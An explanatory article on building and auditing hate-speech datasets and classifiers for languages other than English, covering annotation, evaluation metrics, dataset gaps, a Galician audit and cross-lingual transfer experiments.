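# Hate-speech training data and annotation in languages other than English

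## What hate-speech data is and what it is used for

Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, such as women or a religious or ethnic group, or at people for belonging to one. Nobody can read every post on a large social network, so platforms and researchers look for hate speech with classifiers, which are models that assign each post to a class such as hateful or neutral. A classifier learns these classes from a hate-speech dataset, which is a collection of posts that people have already labelled. Most existing datasets are in English.

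The labels in hate-speech datasets have no agreed definition. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets and found that the creators of 71 had adopted an earlier definition, those of 41 had written their own, and those of 23 had reported none. A class called "hate" may therefore cover rather different content in two datasets.

### From a post to a classifier

Suppose someone in Nigeria writes a tweet in Hausa containing the word *aboki*, which means "friend" in the north of the country but can be an insult in the south. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) built datasets for 15 African languages, including Hausa, and such a tweet would take a fairly typical route through their project.

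Twitter's data service did not support Hausa, so the team searched for tweets by keyword, hashtag, user name and location. Some of the keywords came from native speakers and existing word lists, and others from an anonymous form filled in by followers of social media influencers. The team then deleted retweets, duplicates and tweets of fewer than three words, and masked the user names. Keyword search is the most common way to find posts (Wang and colleagues counted it in 73 of their 135 datasets), but a pilot round in Hausa turned up mostly neutral tweets, because words like *aboki* are harmless in one region and abusive in another. So the team added a step in which annotators picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive from a larger pool.

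Three trained native speakers then read each Hausa tweet under a written guideline and marked it as hateful, abusive or neutral, or set it aside as in another language. If they thought it hateful, they also named the group it attacked. The majority view became the gold label, which everyone then treats as correct. Other projects settle disagreements by bringing in more annotators or holding a meeting. The gold label can depend on who the annotators are, so a panel from the north and a panel from the south could give the *aboki* tweet opposite labels.

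The team split the 6,644 labelled Hausa tweets into 4,566 for training, 1,029 for tuning and 1,049 for testing. During training, software adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output matches the gold labels as closely as possible. Researchers then test the finished classifier on tweets not used in its training and compare its output with the gold labels. The test score therefore measures how often the classifier agrees with the annotators, and if they misread a tweet, a classifier that labels it correctly is marked wrong.

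### Classes and target groups

Some datasets have only two classes, hateful and not hateful. Others commonly have three, including those of Muhammad and colleagues, who called the offensive class "abusive". In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same scheme to 240,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. Shortened versions of their definitions are below, with mild examples from their data, translated into English where necessary.

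| Class | Definition | Example | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Promotes violence against people, or attacks, abuses or threatens them, for a characteristic they are thought to have | "Venezuelans are useless" | National origin |
| Offensive | Contains insults, threats or profanity but is not hateful | "Stop spewing rubbish, fool." | None |
| Neutral | Neither hateful nor offensive | "Reunited by the mercy of God" | None |

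The target group is the group that a hateful post attacks. Muhammad and colleagues gave their annotators a list of targets: ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion, and other. "I hate women" clearly targets gender. AfriHate includes an isiXhosa tweet that targets religion by telling someone that they never went to Sunday school, which an outsider would be unlikely to recognize as hate.

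Including politics in a definition of hate speech is a choice that changes the results a good deal. Tonneau and colleagues counted posts like "Greens are vermin" as hateful, and political hate made up 66% of the hate they found in German tweets. A definition that left politics out would move most of those political tweets to the offensive class.

People and classifiers both struggle to distinguish hateful language from offensive language. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) asked crowd workers to label about 25,000 English tweets containing terms from a hate-speech word list. The workers labelled only 5% as hateful and 76% as offensive. Many users were quoting rap lyrics or using slurs as they did every day among themselves. Labelling all of these tweets as hate speech would amount to accusing many people of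 something that is illegal in Britain, Canada, France and other countries, and would make the serious cases hard to find.

Newer classifiers have the same weakness. Tonneau and colleagues took the best available classifier for each language and country and examined the 50 tweets it scored as most hateful. On average, almost a third of these were offensive but not hateful. Counter-speech, a reply that condemns hate speech and often quotes it, causes a related mistake. Davidson and colleagues found that their own annotators had labelled a tweet as hateful when it called for a boycott over the "Redskins" name. The annotators had probably skimmed the tweet, seen the slur and missed that the tweet objected to it.

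### Scoring a classifier

The usual measures are all calculated from counts like the invented ones below, which show how a classifier sorted 1,000 test posts. Rows show the posts' gold labels, and columns show the classes the classifier chose.

| Gold label | Classified as hateful | Classified as offensive | Classified as neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Offensive | 50 | 230 | 20 | 300 |
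| Neutral | 10 | 20 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 600 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are actually hateful. The classifier flagged 120 posts as hateful and was right about 60, so its precision for the hateful class is 60/120 = 0.50. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier found, here 60/100 = 0.60. If a platform deletes whatever the classifier flags, low precision means it removes posts that aren't hateful, and low recall means it leaves hateful posts up.

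It is easy to raise either precision or recall at the expense of the other. *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) gives the extreme example of a system that finds all the hate speech by flagging every tweet, including the harmless ones. The F1 score combines the two numbers as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it stays low if either of them is low. The hateful class in the table has an F1 of 0.55. Flagging all 1,000 posts would raise recall to 1 but lower precision to 0.10, for an F1 of 0.18.

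The classifier put 860 of the 1,000 posts in the right class, an accuracy of 86%, which sounds much better than an F1 of 0.55. Most of those 860 posts are neutral, and neutral posts are common and easy to classify. Macro F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight, however few posts a class has. The three scores here are 0.55, 0.79 and 0.95, so macro F1 is 0.76.

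Real classifiers show the same gap. Davidson and colleagues trained one with an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision for the hateful class was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. It mislabeled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hateful, but because offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones fifteen to one, these errors made up more than half of the tweets it labeled hateful.

A classifier can fail on one class without a very low macro F1. On a scale of 0 to 100, one classifier that Muhammad and colleagues trained on Yorùbá scored 84.24 for abusive tweets, 80.95 for neutral ones and 6.90 for hateful ones. Its macro F1 of 57.36 looks mediocre, but it was useless for finding hate. The team had only 150 hateful Yorùbá tweets and kept at least 100 for testing, which left at most 50 for training. This shortage may not fully explain the low score, since the isiZulu data was about as scarce and the hateful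 class there reached 68.79. Anyone judging a classifier should check the score for the hateful class as well as the average.

Most classifiers give each post a score, and someone picks the cut-off above which a post counts as hateful. The table of counts describes one cut-off. A higher one would usually raise precision and lower recall. Average precision summarises the whole range of cut-offs as the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is calculated by sorting the posts from highest score to lowest, working out the precision down to each hateful post, and taking the mean. If there are three hateful posts, in places 1, 3 and 6, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and average precision is 0.72. Random scores would give roughly the share of hateful posts in the test set, which is 0.10 in the table. Tonneau and colleagues chose average precision because it suits rare classes.

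### Doing without labels in the language

When a language has few labels, developers can try cross-lingual transfer, in which they train a classifier on labels in another language, often English, and then use it on the language that has few. In zero-shot use, the model gets no labelled examples for the task or the language. For example, a developer might give a large language model a definition of hate speech and a post, and ask which class the post belongs to.

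Code-mixing is the use of two or more languages within one post. People mix Hindi and English so often online that the mixture has a name, Hinglish. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) lists code-mixing and the lack of data among the reasons systems overlook hate in low-resource languages. These languages have little text, few labelled datasets and few language tools, however many people speak them.

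### Who uses the data

Platforms are the most obvious users of hate-speech data. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would use AI systems for more of its content enforcement and rely less on outside moderation firms (Meta, 2026). The company had previously covered about 80 languages, and the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the training material included earlier decisions by human reviewers in appeals.

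Meta says that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people do and find 10% more violations. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees complain the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. These accounts can both be true, because the 13% is an average, which can improve while results in one language get worse. Checking whether this has happened in Hausa or Tamil requires labelled posts in those languages.

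Researchers use classifiers to monitor hate and incivility across millions of posts. Many have relied on Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity, a broader category than hate speech that includes ordinary rudeness. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 50 used it to measure online discourse and 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers. Its scores changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model, sometimes without announcing it. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The service shuts down on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

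Developers of language models are another large group of users. Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 papers that used Perspective API to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate models, for instance by scoring their output. A classifier's errors affect both uses. An early version of Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and a filter with that fault would remove harmless writing about gay people.

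### What a shortage does

A classifier trained on few examples from a language cannot distinguish a local slur from a harmless local word, so it leaves hate up and takes innocent posts down. People who don't know the language make the same two errors. Chamisa (2026) describes how Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker, moderated TikTok videos in Kenya, many of them in languages he did not understand. He usually left a video up if nobody had reported it and nothing looked wrong, and took it down if many people had reported it. Under that rule, a group could silence someone by organising enough complaints, and hate that nobody reported could stay up.

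The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic dialects, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, which are considered low-resource because they have little training data. Users in all four language groups worried about the spread of hate speech, and Tamil and Quechua speakers worried especially about wrongful removals, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council.

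Developers of a hate-speech classifier for a language other than English usually start by checking which datasets already exist and estimating how many labelled examples they need in the language itself. They work out whether translated or machine-generated posts can supply some of the data, and collect the rest from what speakers have written. Then they choose annotators, measure and settle disagreements between them, and arrange their pay and protection, since the job consists of reading abuse. They first test the classifier with functional tests, which are sets of short written cases that each check a single ability, such as recognising negated hate. They then test it on a random sample of real posts, where precision is lower because hate is far rarer than in most datasets.

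## Taking stock of the datasets that exist in a language

Before collecting data, a team should find out what others have already labelled in the language. The usual place to start is the Hate Speech Dataset Catalogue, a public list linked to a 2020 review of training data by Bertie Vidgen and Leon Derczynski. It covers 124 papers and 25 languages, but Wang and colleagues note that few of the papers are from after 2023.

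### How many datasets there are

The survey by Wang and colleagues is also one of the most recent counts. They assembled 135 datasets in 36 languages by taking the catalogue and adding papers from 2023 onward that they found through Google Scholar. They included datasets of offensive language, harassment and cyberbullying as well as hate speech. English had 55 datasets, Italian and German had 8 each, and twelve languages or varieties, including Bengali, Urdu and Polish, had one each. Another 9 datasets contained code-mixed posts, and English was one of the mixed languages in all 9.

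Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), who also built *HateDay*, had already made a stricter count for eight widely spoken languages in *From Languages to Geographies*. They started with 80 candidates from the catalogue and 20 from an earlier review, then found 43 more by searching Google for each language and reading the first three pages of results. They kept 75 of these 143 candidates. A dataset had to come with a description of how it was made, be obtainable by the team, and be specifically about hate speech. Most of the rejected datasets covered toxic or offensive language in general.

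| Language | Datasets counted by Wang and colleagues | Datasets kept by Tonneau and colleagues | Their candidates | Candidates found only by web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55 | 29 | 75 | 7 |
| Arabic | 6 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| German | 8 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Spanish | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| French | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Turkish | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Portuguese | 7 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Indonesian | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

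(The first column of numbers adds regional varieties such as Mexican Spanish to the main language and leaves out datasets that mix languages.)

Web searches (last column) supplied only 7 of the 75 English candidates but 36 of the 68 in other languages. A team that used only the catalogue and the earlier review would therefore have missed more than half of the non-English candidates. Wang and colleagues found fewer Arabic and Turkish datasets despite a broader definition and a later date, probably because they did not search language by language.

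Tonneau and colleagues report that English's share of datasets in their eight languages fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023, while Wang and colleagues saw no decline. The 2016 figure is based on only two datasets, so some fall was almost inevitable. By both counts, English now accounts for about four in ten datasets.

Counts like these go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues list a single dataset for Hausa, and their list does not include AfriHate, which also appeared in 2025. Regional reviews fill some of the gaps. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Hate Speech in African Languages*, Gufu, Mbogho and Ombui (2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2024 and found most of it in West Africa, East Africa and the Horn of Africa. The datasets included 30,000 Amharic texts and 12,812 posts in Afaan Oromo, both from Facebook. They also describe a Nigerian collection that nominally covered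 English, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin but was 97.2% English, so it is worth counting the posts in each language before relying on a dataset's description.

Poria and Huang (2025), in *Bhaasha, Bhāṣā, Zaban*, found hate-speech data for several large South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil, but almost none for the region's 245 Tibeto-Burman and 84 Iranian languages. Even in the large languages, some datasets are not public, according to their inventory. One covers hate speech in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, and another covers homophobia in Telugu, Kannada and Gujarati.

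Finding datasets in smaller languages takes more patience. For *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*, Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026) searched for each language under all its common names, since "Pulaar" may appear in one paper and "Fula" or "Fulfulde" in another. They followed citations in both directions and read the publication lists of researchers who work on the languages. They also searched Hugging Face, GitHub and Kaggle, where developers share data and code, because much usable material never appears in a journal or at a conference.

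### Where the posts and the annotators come from

A dataset in Spanish may still be a poor fit for Peru or Ecuador. The verb *fregar*, for example, can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador. Tonneau and colleagues therefore tried to work out which countries the posts in English, Arabic and Spanish datasets came from.

The researchers used tweet IDs from 19 datasets to look up each tweet's location through Twitter's data service or, failing that, the place listed in its author's profile. Google's mapping service matched these places to countries, with 92–96% accuracy in spot checks. The researchers then compared the tweet authors' countries with those of everyone who had tweeted in the same language on one day in 2022, the Facebook and Instagram audience, and all speakers of the language.

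Most of the English tweets came from the United States and Britain, most of the Arabic ones from Jordan, and most of the Spanish ones from Chile and Spain. Each of these countries had a far larger share of the tweets than of the language's speakers. India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented in the English data, Egypt, Algeria and Iraq in the Arabic, and Colombia, Venezuela and Peru in the Spanish. In general, richer countries were overrepresented and poorer ones underrepresented.

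The causes of the skew differ by language. For English, countries' shares of the datasets tracked their shares of Twitter users (a correlation of 0.99), so much of the skew comes from where Twitter users live. The correlation was only 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic, where dataset creators had often chosen a country on purpose. One team used Chilean slang as search terms. Another collected 403,688 tweets from users in Jordan, 84% of the Arabic posts in the survey, so the Arabic result mostly describes a single dataset. Someone building a classifier for Egypt could leave that dataset out, but would then have much less data.

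The English result is the least reliable because the team could determine a location for only 8% of the posts in the English datasets, compared with 27% for Spanish and 52% for Arabic. People who share their location may also differ from those who don't.

Tonneau and colleagues also checked whether each dataset's documentation gave the origin of both the posts and the annotators. About two-thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets gave both origins and had at least a partial match between them. None of the English datasets did. Many named only the crowdsourcing site that supplied the annotators, and such sites have workers all over the world. In one large English dataset that did list annotators' nationalities, 48% were from Venezuela. Arabic projects may be more careful because a Syrian annotator may not understand a Moroccan post at all, whereas an English speaker from elsewhere can read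 a tweet from Lagos without recognizing an insult in it.

### Faults to check for

The first thing to check in a dataset is its definition of hate speech, because that determines whether a team can use the labels at all. *Explain the Flag* (2026) reports that many English, Greek and French datasets include profanity and personal insults that do not count as hate speech under its own definition. For that study, three annotators relabelled each test post. A paper that only uses a dataset may not give the definition; *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that very few computer science papers on hate speech state which one they use. The survey by Wang and colleagues showed that the paper introducing a dataset usually does define the term, so that paper is worth consulting.

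Merging datasets makes the problem worse. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) combines 16 datasets in four languages and, to get two classes, counts offensive posts from three of the datasets as hate. The researchers acknowledge that this may make recall look better than it is. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), which covers 14 languages, does the reverse and counts everything except hate speech as non-hate. Of the English tweets that Davidson and colleagues labelled, 81% would count as hateful under the first rule and only 5% under the second.

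A platform's own rules may also match neither version. In *HATEPRISM*, Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025) compared 38 dataset papers covering 20 languages with national laws and platform policies. They judged 16% of the papers to be in line with countries' regulations and 8% with the rules of the platform the posts came from. A moderation team would therefore need to compare the annotators' guideline with its own policy, and relabel a sample if they differ.

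Several other faults are easier to spot. The cases below come from the inventory that Tonneau and colleagues compiled.

| Fault | Case | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword sampling | For a Mexican dataset of 11,000 tweets, researchers searched for nouns that refer to LGBTQ+ people | The data lacks hate that avoids those nouns |
| One platform | Eleven of the 12 Arabic datasets came only from Twitter, and the twelfth consists of invented test cases | Nothing shows how a classifier would do on Facebook comments |
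| Old posts | An Indonesian dataset consists of 713 tweets about the 2017 election for governor of Jakarta | The candidates, the issues and some of the insults have changed |
| Few hateful examples | Another Indonesian dataset has 572 Instagram comments, 286 of them labelled "HS" | Splitting 286 comments between training and testing leaves little for either |
| No record of the annotators | The inventory describes the people who labelled 3,353 Arabic tweets only as workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks | Nobody can tell whether they knew the dialects |

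Two faults are common in existing datasets. Of the 135 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, half used Twitter and 78 had no information about the annotators' backgrounds.

A high proportion of hateful examples can be misleading too. In *TeamHerald@CHIPSAL 2026*, Acharya, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) used a Nepali collection with 1,068 training memes, 720 of them hateful. To balance the classes, they repeated memes until each class had 1,500, but the harmless class still contained only 348 different memes. They warn that their scores do not estimate performance on real social media, where hate is much rarer.

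Annotator agreement is also worth looking up. In one Portuguese dataset of 5,668 tweets, three students, all native speakers, labelled each tweet under a written definition. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The definition may be part of the reason, since it includes subtle and humorous hate, which people read differently. Three other students might well have labelled many of the tweets differently, and a classifier trained on this data would learn a good deal of noise.

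Perfect agreement between annotators should also raise suspicion. All three Indonesian datasets in the inventory have 100% agreement because their creators removed every post on which annotators disagreed. The remaining posts are the easy ones, so a classifier will score higher on them than it would on unfiltered posts.

Even the published size of a dataset may be wrong. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024) gives 520 tweets for the Jakarta election dataset, not 713. It also gives 16,914 tweets for an Arabic dataset on religious hate, while Tonneau and colleagues give 6,136. The larger number is close to the size of a well-known English dataset, so it may be a copying error. The only safe course is to download the file and count the rows, the hateful posts and the duplicates.

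### Posts that nobody can retrieve

Some datasets are not available to download. Tonneau and colleagues could not obtain three of the six Indonesian datasets they had identified as relevant, or three of the eight Portuguese ones. Some creators withhold their data on purpose. Wang and colleagues mention a German dataset on antisemitism that its creators withheld because they feared misuse. Other datasets, such as the Portuguese tweets, are released with restrictions, so a team should read the licence before planning around a dataset. A licence that permits research may not cover a commercial product or the publication of a translated version.

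Other datasets exist only as lists of tweet IDs. Researchers publish these to protect users, so that when someone deletes a tweet, it also disappears from the dataset. Anyone who wants the text must look up each ID through Twitter's data service, a step known as rehydration. *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) warned that deletions might make it impossible to rebuild a full dataset. Hateful tweets are probably the most likely to disappear, since platforms remove them, so the remaining tweets may contain a smaller share of hate speech than the original dataset.

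In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ended free access for academics. *The End of the Rehydration Era*, by Dennis Assenmacher and colleagues, covers the consequences for sharing data. A list of tweet IDs is now of little use to a team that cannot pay to look them up. Collecting new tweets also costs money, so a team that wanted to repeat AfriHate's Twitter searches in another African language would need a budget or another platform.

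It is hard to say how many planned datasets this stopped. *When Does Hate Transfer?*, a study from October 2026, uses posts from roughly 2016 to 2023. That end date fits the loss of access, although the usual delay between collecting posts and publishing them could partly explain it. Researchers are still comparing new models on posts that are at least three years old.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend that dataset creators publish an anonymised copy of the text and share the full data on request, under conditions that protect users. This would keep a dataset usable after a platform closes its data service, but users could no longer remove a post from the dataset by deleting it.

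### A worked audit: Galician

Galician is a language of north-western Spain, closely related to Portuguese. Its official spelling resembles Spanish spelling, but some people use one closer to Portuguese. In *Bridging Gaps in Hate Speech Detection*, Piot, Pichel Campos and Parapar (2025) looked for hate-speech data in Galician. They also searched in European Spanish and European Portuguese because they might be able to borrow data from these neighbouring languages.

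In December 2024 the team searched three libraries of academic papers, combining words such as "hateful", "toxic" and "misogyny" with "dataset" or "corpus" and the names of the three languages. The search returned 1,246 results, some of them presumably duplicates, and two dataset catalogues supplied another 16. The team accepted only new datasets of social media text with human labels and a compatible definition of hate speech. For Spanish and Portuguese, it accepted only the European varieties.

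| Stage | Galician | European Portuguese | European Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first filter, before separating regional varieties | 1 | 13 | 28 |
| Datasets that met every condition | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Datasets the team could obtain | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The only Galician resource described is a collection for detecting misogyny, derived from a Spanish dataset. Even if its owners released it, it would not help with racist or religious hate, and its posts presumably reflect what people in Spain write in Spanish. Most of the Portuguese data was Brazilian, which made it less promising than it first looked. Some of the datasets in the search had no download link, and their creators could not be reached.

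Spanish is the remaining language. Some of the ten datasets were public, while others required an email or formal authorisation. Two of the ten are examples of what a Galician project could borrow.

| Dataset | Size | Labels | Possible use for Galician | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETESTS 2024 | 12,111 news comments and tweets, mostly about immigration | Racial stereotypes, stated or implied | Training material on hostility to immigrants | A stereotype is not always hate speech, so some posts need new labels |
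| EXIST 2021 | About 5,700 posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network | Sexist or not, and the type of sexism | Training material on sexism | Covers one target group |

A team could train a classifier on the Spanish posts and test it on Galician, or translate the posts into Galician first. Piot and colleagues translated them into both Galician spellings, so anyone repeating the audit today would find more Galician data than they did.

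None of this can show how well a classifier works on posts by Galician speakers. That requires a native test set that covers several target groups and both spellings, with a record of who labelled it. The audit found no such test set, so a Galician project would have to make one first.

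## Estimating how many labels the language itself needs

A team that can use labels from another language, as a Galician team could use Spanish ones, still has to decide how many posts in the target language to pay annotators to label. Experiments so far suggest that the first few hundred target-language labels matter most, and that labels from other languages help a great deal until a team has those few hundred but add very little afterwards. For a few pairs of languages, labels from the other language alone have matched a full dataset in the target language, but it is hard to predict which pairs this will work for.

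### Borrowing from one other language

Cross-lingual transfer works because the classifier starts as a multilingual model, already trained on text in many languages. Developers then fine-tune it (train it further) on labelled posts. If the model represents an Arabic insult and its Persian equivalent similarly, Arabic labels also improve its results on Persian.

For *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Zahra Bokaei, Walid Magdy and Bonnie Webber fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on hate-speech data in 14 languages, making a separate classifier for each language. They tested each classifier on all 14 languages. They cut the larger datasets to about 10,000 posts, roughly half of them hateful, so that English would not do better just because it had more data. The smallest dataset, Persian, had 2,060 training posts. The table shows some of their results as macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

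| Language of the test posts | Native labels | A good source | A worse source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | Arabic, 80 | English, 56 |
| Bengali | 79 | Urdu, 79 | Spanish, 54 |
| Malay | 78 | Indonesian, 78 | Turkish, 39 |
| Spanish | 90 | English, 74 | Chinese, 42 |
| German | 90 | English, 69 | Bengali, 42 |

Random guessing would score about 50 on these test sets, so training on Turkish labels gave worse results for Malay than guessing. English is the usual source of labels because it has so much data, but it worked poorly for Persian. It did better on French, Spanish and German, but still scored 16 to 21 points below labels in those languages.

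Transfer often works better in one direction than in the other. Indonesian labels matched native ones on Malay, but training on Malay labels gave a score of 63 on Indonesian, against 82 with native labels. Bokaei and colleagues attribute this to the small number of hateful posts in the Malay data. Results also depend on the model. When they repeated the experiment with Gemma-4-4B, a newer Google model, Urdu labels still matched native ones on Hindi, but Arabic labels fell 7 points short of native ones on Persian.

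The researchers also read some of the posts that the classifiers got right and wrong. Classifiers could recognise blatant hate even in a language distant from the one they were trained on. One trained on Persian recognised a French post telling a "filthy race" to die. One trained on Spanish caught crude abuse of feminists in Chinese, but missed a comment that belittled women by alluding to a Tang emperor and the family said to have ruined him. The Urdu classifier often missed sarcasm in Bengali. These examples were hand-picked, so they show what kind of post classifiers trained on borrowed labels miss, but not how often they miss it.

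In a 2021 study, Debora Nozza found that classifiers trained in one language could not handle taboo expressions specific to another. English labels don't show whether a Spanish swear word is an attack or just an exclamation.

### Combining several languages

If one foreign dataset helps, thirteen might seem better. Bokaei and colleagues tried this by training a single classifier on all 14 languages at once. In another version, every language supplied the same number of posts, 1,000 hateful and 1,000 not. They also looked for clusters, groups of languages whose labels worked well on each other, and trained one classifier per cluster. They found five:

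- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- English, French, Spanish and German

| Language | Native labels only | All 14 languages | Equal amounts of all 14 | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Arabic | 91 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
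| Korean | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Chinese | 75 | 72 | 76 | 78 |
| Turkish | 90 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| French | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Indonesian | 82 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
| Urdu | 85 | 88 | 87 | 90 |
| German | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |

Pooling the data from all the languages lowered scores by 16 points each for Persian and Malay and by 13 for Bengali, while scores for English and the other European languages rose. Using equal amounts of data from each language did not solve the problem, so the volume of data from the larger languages can't be the whole explanation. Training within a cluster raised scores or left them unchanged. The average gain in the table is 2.9 points, although the paper's text gives 5.62.

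When the researchers trained only on the other languages in a cluster, Persian still scored 83 and Arabic 93, better than with their own labels. If this result holds, a language with the right neighbours needs no native training data, but it would be risky to plan a project around it before someone has repeated it. In the tests with the Gemma models, no single neighbour in that cluster took Arabic above 71. The baselines for Hindi and Bengali in the experiment that left out the tested language (80 and 70) also differ from those in the main results (85 and 79).

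A team working in a fifteenth language would have to guess which cluster it belongs to. Bokaei and colleagues tested three predictors of how well one language's labels work on another. Similarity between the languages, measured from a database of grammatical features and family relationships, had a correlation of 0.46 with the transfer score. The correlation was 0.35 for overlap between the years of collection and −0.19 for difference in dataset size, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Indonesian labels scored 79 on Persian, for example, although the languages are unrelated. The researchers suspect that shared religious and political themes play a part, but they did not measure this. Trying two or three candidate languages on a small native test set is therefore safer than relying on language family. Developers have nonetheless begun to use clusters for planning. *CREST* (2025)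 uses them to pick 13 training languages, with translated data, for a safety filter meant to cover 100.

Each score reflects the dataset as well as the language, so the clusters may not be purely about language. The Bengali posts come from YouTube and Facebook, the Arabic ones from Twitter in 2016–2018, and the Chinese ones from unspecified websites. The Turkish definition of hate speech centres on threats and incitement against people because of some trait, while the Urdu one also includes profanity and insults. The English, French, Spanish and German posts all come from collections that Tonneau and colleagues assembled, covering the same years, so those four languages might transfer well partly because their datasets are alike. Native labels also have an advantage because the training and test posts come from the same dataset, with the same annotators and rules.

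### What each batch of native labels adds

The standard experiment on this question comes from *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022), in which Röttger, Nozza and colleagues simulated a team that labels its data bit by bit. They drew random samples of 10 to 2,000 posts from existing datasets in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian. They then fine-tuned XLM-T, a multilingual model trained partly on tweets, on each sample. They drew ten samples of each size and averaged the scores, because results from as few as 20 posts can easily vary by chance.

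They also tried training the model on 20,000 English posts first. The figures below are for the English dataset that helped most in Spanish, a set of posts that annotators wrote to be hard for classifiers.

| Native labels | Spanish | Spanish, English first | Hindi | Hindi, English first | Average of five languages | Average, English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 | 63 | 47 | 52 | 43 | 59 |
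| 20 | 48 | 66 | 47 | 52 | 44 | 59 |
| 50 | 55 | 70 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 63 |
| 100 | 60 | 72 | 47 | 53 | 54 | 65 |
| 200 | 70 | 75 | 47 | 56 | 65 | 68 |
| 500 | 77 | 78 | 54 | 57 | 69 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 81 | 56 | 59 | 71 | 71 |
| 2,000 | 81 | 82 | 56 | 60 | 72 | 72 |

Without English training data, going from 20 to 200 native labels added 21 points on average, and going from 200 to 2,000 added only 7. Adding English data raised scores by 15 points with 20 native labels, 3 points with 200 and less than 1 point with 2,000. In Portuguese, a classifier trained on English data and 100 native labels did as well as one trained on 300 native labels alone.

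Performance on Hindi barely improved at first. Only 12% of the posts in the Hindi dataset are hateful, so a sample of 200 contains about 25 hateful examples, compared with over 80 in Spanish.

More native labels can make a classifier worse if the posts are too alike. The Arabic posts came from searches for keywords about hatred between Islamic sects. As the number of Arabic labels grew from 20 to 2,000, the score of the classifier with English training rose from 52 to 70 on held-out posts from the same dataset, but fell from 60 to 31 on a set of functional tests covering seven target groups. On those tests, it increasingly tended to label almost everything as harmless. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small batch, checking what it adds, and collecting later batches in different ways.

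Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) replicated these results in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, with scores 2 points lower on average and the same flattening. They also tested models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, having them decide whether "This text is hate speech" follows from a given post. This helped when there was no English hate-speech data to start from, but with suitable English data the simpler method was hard to beat.

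In the more recent *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval* (2025), Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser studied which foreign labels to borrow. They gathered about 266,000 labelled posts, two-thirds of them English. They used software to turn each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then to find the foreign posts closest in meaning to the few native ones. They fine-tuned XLM-T on the native posts and these neighbours together.

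With 20 native labels, adding 2,000 retrieved posts raised the average score across eight languages from 50 to 62. With 200 native labels, the same number of retrieved posts added only 1.4 points, and the gain was about the same with 2,000 native labels. Retrieving 20,000 posts usually gave worse results than retrieving 2,000, which is consistent with indiscriminate pooling having worsened results for Persian and Malay. The method is useful for a team that has just started labelling, and the team doesn't have to pick a source language by hand.

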